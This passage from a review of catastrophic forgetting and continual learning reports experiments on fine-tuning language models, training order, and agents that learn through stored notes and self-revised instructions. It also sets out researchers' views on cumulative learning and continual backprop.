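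To test this link, Shenfeld and colleagues used a small network that had learned to recognise clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones. They trained it further on the digits and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The network had to name a digit, and any even digit counted as correct for an image of an even digit, so many solutions were equally good.

A curve based on KL divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), regardless of training method. The total change in the weights explained 34 per cent. Weighting each change by the Fisher information, as elastic weight consolidation does, raised this to 58 per cent. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71 per cent.

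An invented example shows why reinforcement learning tends to find a nearby solution. Suppose the original network, given an image of an even digit, answers "2" with probability 0.4, "8" with probability 0.1, and an odd digit the rest of the time. The table compares three ways to make every answer correct.

| Network | "2" | "8" | Odd digits | Divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
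| Drops the wrong answers | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always answers "2" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Always answers "8" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.30 |

Reinforcement learning samples the network's own answers and keeps those that earn a reward, which moves the network towards the solution in the second row. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that this is the fully correct solution closest to the original network. Supervised fine-tuning moves the network towards whichever solution its labels specify, even the one in the last row.

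The proof and the table use the divergence with the two models swapped, because the version above would be infinite for a network that never gives an odd answer. The swapped version predicted forgetting almost as well (R² = 0.93).

If forgetting depends on the distance and not the training method, supervised learning with the right labels should cause as little forgetting as reinforcement learning. The researchers worked out the closest fully correct labels for the digits task and trained a network on them. It forgot even less than the networks trained by reinforcement learning.

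They also tested another group's proposal that reinforcement learning benefits from penalties for wrong answers. On the science questions, a method that trained only on the model's own correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as one that also penalized its wrong answers. Adding wrong answers to training on outside data did not help. The source of the answers therefore mattered more than the penalties.

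This fits the older account in which forgetting requires both overlap and error. A model already gives a reasonable probability to the answers it generates itself, so learning from them requires smaller corrections than learning from unfamiliar ones. But Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they have no mechanism for why a larger shift on the new task does more damage to old ones, and they did not test the relationship in the largest models.

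Harmon and colleagues, by contrast, saw similar forgetting after supervised and reinforcement training, and grouped the two together. The released models they compared differed in data, starting point and amount of training, and they did not match the models for performance on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues controlled for these differences, so their comparison is better evidence about the effect of the training method. Harmon and colleagues' results suggest that in practice other choices can matter as much as the method.

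### Documents in a fixed cycle

Large models can also partly recover from forgetting before they are trained on the old material again. In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with a billion weights on 100 news articles, going through them five times in the same order. They trained on one article at a time, taking ten gradient steps before moving to the next.

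After training on the first article, the model gradually forgot it. In the second cycle, however, its loss on that article peaked around the sixtieth article and then fell. By the time the article returned, the model had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten since last training on it. Yang and colleagues call this anticipatory recovery.

The recovery did not happen when the other 99 articles were shuffled in every cycle, even though the first article still returned after the same number of steps. The recovery therefore depended on the fixed order of the articles.

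The effect was also much stronger in a model with 410 million weights than in one with 160 million, and it grew further in larger models. Large models that started from random weights showed it too, though less strongly than pretrained ones. Some large image-recognition networks behaved in the same way.

The researchers also tested the models on each article just before training on it. The table gives the average loss (lower is better) from the second cycle onwards.

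| Weights in the model | Fixed order | Shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 1.09 | 1.34 |
| 1 billion | 1.03 | 1.51 |
| 1.4 billion | 1.14 | 1.51 |
| 2.8 billion | 1.34 | 1.79 |

This measure favours the fixed order because it tests the model on each article when recovery is greatest. It suits a learner that mainly needs to be ready for what comes next, but a high score does not mean the model remembers all 100 articles well at any one time. The experiment also tested the models on their training text, so it measures memory for particular articles rather than general knowledge.

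Anticipatory recovery probably occurred because neighbouring articles had become similar inside the model, so training on one improved performance on others nearby. As the cycle came round, training on the first article's neighbours partly restored performance on it. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the model had learned the sequence, and it fits the finding that training on an article improved performance on the one before it nearly as much as on the one after it.

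### Two skills in blocks

The articles returned many times, but a developer who adds skills to a model may train it on each skill only once. In *The Free-Recipe Limit*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared blocked and interleaved fine-tuning in language models that had been pretrained but not trained further. In their main comparison, they fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on two branches of competition mathematics, such as algebra and geometry. They tested six pairs of branches, with the same amount of data for each branch, and repeated every run three times.

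Interleaving was better in all six pairs. It raised the sum of the two accuracies by 0.048, or about 2.4 percentage points per branch. About three quarters of the difference came from the branch that the blocked model had learned first and then partly forgotten, so a test of only the most recent branch would have missed most of the effect.

Even a large pretrained model forgets when trained on blocked data, but the effect here was modest, about the same size as the improvement from doubling the training data (0.046). The branches had much in common, and a pretrained model already has some mathematical ability, so the result may not hold for more distant skills.

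The effect of which branch came first was much harder to assess. The largest difference between two orders was 0.062, but when the researchers repeated the whole experiment twice, the same difference was 0.010 and then −0.015. For two of the six pairs, the difference changed sign between repeats. Within a single run, the advantage switched from one order to the other three times during training. Chen and colleagues argue that a search through many training orders will always produce an apparent winner, and that its lead is often due to chance.

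To study direct conflict, the researchers then randomly divided a set of mathematics problems into two halves and wrote the answers differently in each, for example as numerals in one half and as words in the other. Both versions were correct, but a model could give only one at a time.

Models trained on blocked and interleaved schedules solved about equally many problems but wrote the answers differently. The share of correct answers written in one of the two formats differed by 0.27 between the schedules. The difference was 0.44 in another version, where half the answers had 1 added to them, and 0.005 when both halves used the same format.

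In their theory, the last block alone determines the answers on which the two conventions disagree, while interleaving produces a compromise between the conventions. This difference could fail to show up in scores for overall ability, but a user would notice it immediately.

When the researchers added a context cue by stating the required convention in each training problem, the difference between schedules shrank to 0.001. A cue had not protected McCloskey and Cohen's network, but the language model had probably learned in pretraining to change its answers according to written instructions.

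The researchers constructed the conflicts themselves, and all their experiments used supervised fine-tuning on mathematics. Of the 26 predictions they made in advance, 18 held up and five failed.

### Agents that learn with frozen weights

Forgetting in these experiments comes from changes to the weights. In 2026, many AI agents instead learned with frozen weights, by writing notes, storing examples or revising their own instructions. Gradient updates can't overwrite what these agents have learned, but the agents can still lose or misuse what they have written.

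Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, tested three of these methods with Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash model:

- **ReasoningBank** stores a short lesson from each task, and retrieves the one whose original task most resembles the current one.
- **GEPA** rewrites a shared section of the agent's instructions after reviewing its attempts.
- **Meta-Harness** can change the instructions, notes and program that control the agent, and keeps a change only if it improves performance on the current kind of task.

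The agents worked through four streams of tasks in blocks of 50. The tasks were to query a database, call software functions for a user, or run simulated science experiments. Nobody told the agents when the kind of task changed. After every block, the researchers tested them on new tasks of every kind in that stream. The table shows changes in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the four streams.

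| Method | Gain just after its own block | Loss during other blocks | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | 3.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| GEPA | 6.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

Part of the loss was on kinds of task the agent had not yet practised. After two blocks on databases, for instance, GEPA's instructions told the agent to explore before acting. On function-calling tasks where the user had left out information, this encouraged the agent to look things up instead of asking, and accuracy fell to 6.8 points below its starting level.

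GEPA gained and lost the most because its rules applied to every task. It did not reliably keep old advice when it added new advice, although the agent had room for both. When the stream moved from databases to function calls, GEPA condensed seven sections of database advice (3,386 characters) into one of 1,034 characters, and the 4-point gain on one of the databases had disappeared by the end. In another stream, it added new sections and kept the old ones word for word, and there was no forgetting.

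Losses were largest when similar tasks required opposite behaviour. In one block, the user left out information and the agent had to ask for it. In the next, the user supplied everything and unnecessary questions counted as errors. The GEPA agent asked for missing information in 30 per cent of test cases after the first block, but in only 11 per cent after the second. Its gain on the first kind of task fell from 15.5 points to 2.5.

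ReasoningBank kept its old lessons but often retrieved ones that did not apply. Requests of different kinds looked as similar to each other as requests of the same kind did, and by the end, ReasoningBank retrieved a lesson from the opposite block on 52 per cent of the tasks with missing information. The gain on those tasks dropped from 12.5 to 4.5 points. A stricter similarity threshold would not help, because the requests differed in what they left out and hardly at all in their wording.

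These failures resemble those of a network that shares weights between tasks. A shared instruction can help with new tasks but also interfere with them, while choosing between separate lessons requires a good context cue.

The researchers repeated the stream with four kinds of task, this time choosing each task's kind at random, but this did not solve the problem. The table compares the final gains.

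| Method | Blocked stream | Mixed stream |
|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| GEPA | 5.8 | 0.9 |
| Meta-Harness | 0.8 | 1.9 |

Order still mattered for GEPA, but blocks worked better than a mixed stream. In the mixed stream, rules for the four kinds of task competed for space in the instructions throughout, and both kinds of database task ended below their starting accuracy. Blocks may also make it easier to work out a rule, since people and the language models in the in-context account did so from blocked examples. However, the comparison covers only one set of tasks, and the reruns in *The Free-Recipe Limit* suggest that a single difference between schedules may be unreliable.

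Other work on agents also points to retrieval as a source of interference. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) reports a code-repair experiment that kept the stored skills fixed and varied only the range of tasks that could retrieve them. That range determined whether a skill that helped with one family of tasks raised or lowered overall performance. *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents* (2026) compares such failures to proactive interference in people, in which older memories get in the way of newer ones, but does not assume that the mechanisms are the same.

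Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCL*, tested agents with different memory systems on coding, research and language reasoning tasks. They designed some task streams so that later tasks could reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones, and compared these with ordinary streams that did not guarantee this. On the designed streams, the agents differed more clearly in how well they learned. On the ordinary streams and on separate test tasks, memory often brought little benefit and sometimes made performance worse.

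In *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), plain in-context learning, which keeps earlier work in the model's input, beat dedicated memory systems. The benchmark tested agents in six fields, including software engineering and forecasting disease outbreaks. The tasks in each field shared a hidden structure that an agent could discover as it worked, such as the layout of a codebase or an opponent's strategy. Agents often read too much into their latest observations or failed to reuse what they had learned.

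### Is forgetting still the main problem?

Lampinen argues that model size, pretraining and fairly standard training methods have greatly reduced catastrophic forgetting, though not eliminated it. Lampinen considers cumulative learning, in which each thing learned makes the next easier, the harder problem. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns a new one faster and may understand the old ones better as a result. Language models have trained on an enormous range of tasks but do not reliably learn a new field with comparable efficiency.

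The results from released models support the first part of this position, although some stages still make a model lose 10 to 20 per cent of its answers in some subjects. The agent benchmarks support the second part, since agents often failed to build on earlier tasks even when they still had a record of them. But agents can also forget, so the two problems are not entirely separate.

Lampinen suggests combining existing methods, so that a model writes notes, retrieves them when needed, and later trains on their contents. Another option Lampinen suggests is to remove the sharp division between in-context and in-weight learning. A 2026 talk by Stephanie Chan, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, connects the two kinds of learning in a similar way. Chan hypothesizes that a model can direct its weight changes more precisely if it has identified the current task from its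 input.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed think the learning algorithm itself has to change. In 2026 they discussed their new company, Oak Lab, in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Sutton called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps resetting a small number of little-used hidden units during training. He and Javed also argue that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent can't learn everything it needs in advance and must keep learning.

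The evidence for continual backprop mainly concerns loss of plasticity. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Sutton and Dohare state that deep learning "does not work" for continual learning, meaning that learning slows, eventually to a very low level. Resetting unused units gives a network capacity for new tasks but does not stop new learning from changing the units used for old tasks.

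Sutton's *The Oak Architecture* describes an agent in which every weight has its own learning rate, which the agent adjusts by checking how well its learning generalizes. Such an agent could protect what some weights store by learning to change them slowly, much as elastic weight consolidation does, but without being told when a task ends. Results from the streaming agents that Elsayed and colleagues developed lend some support to the general approach. However, those agents mostly learned in unchanging environments, so the results provide little evidence about whether an agent like Sutton's would remember a task it had stopped practising.
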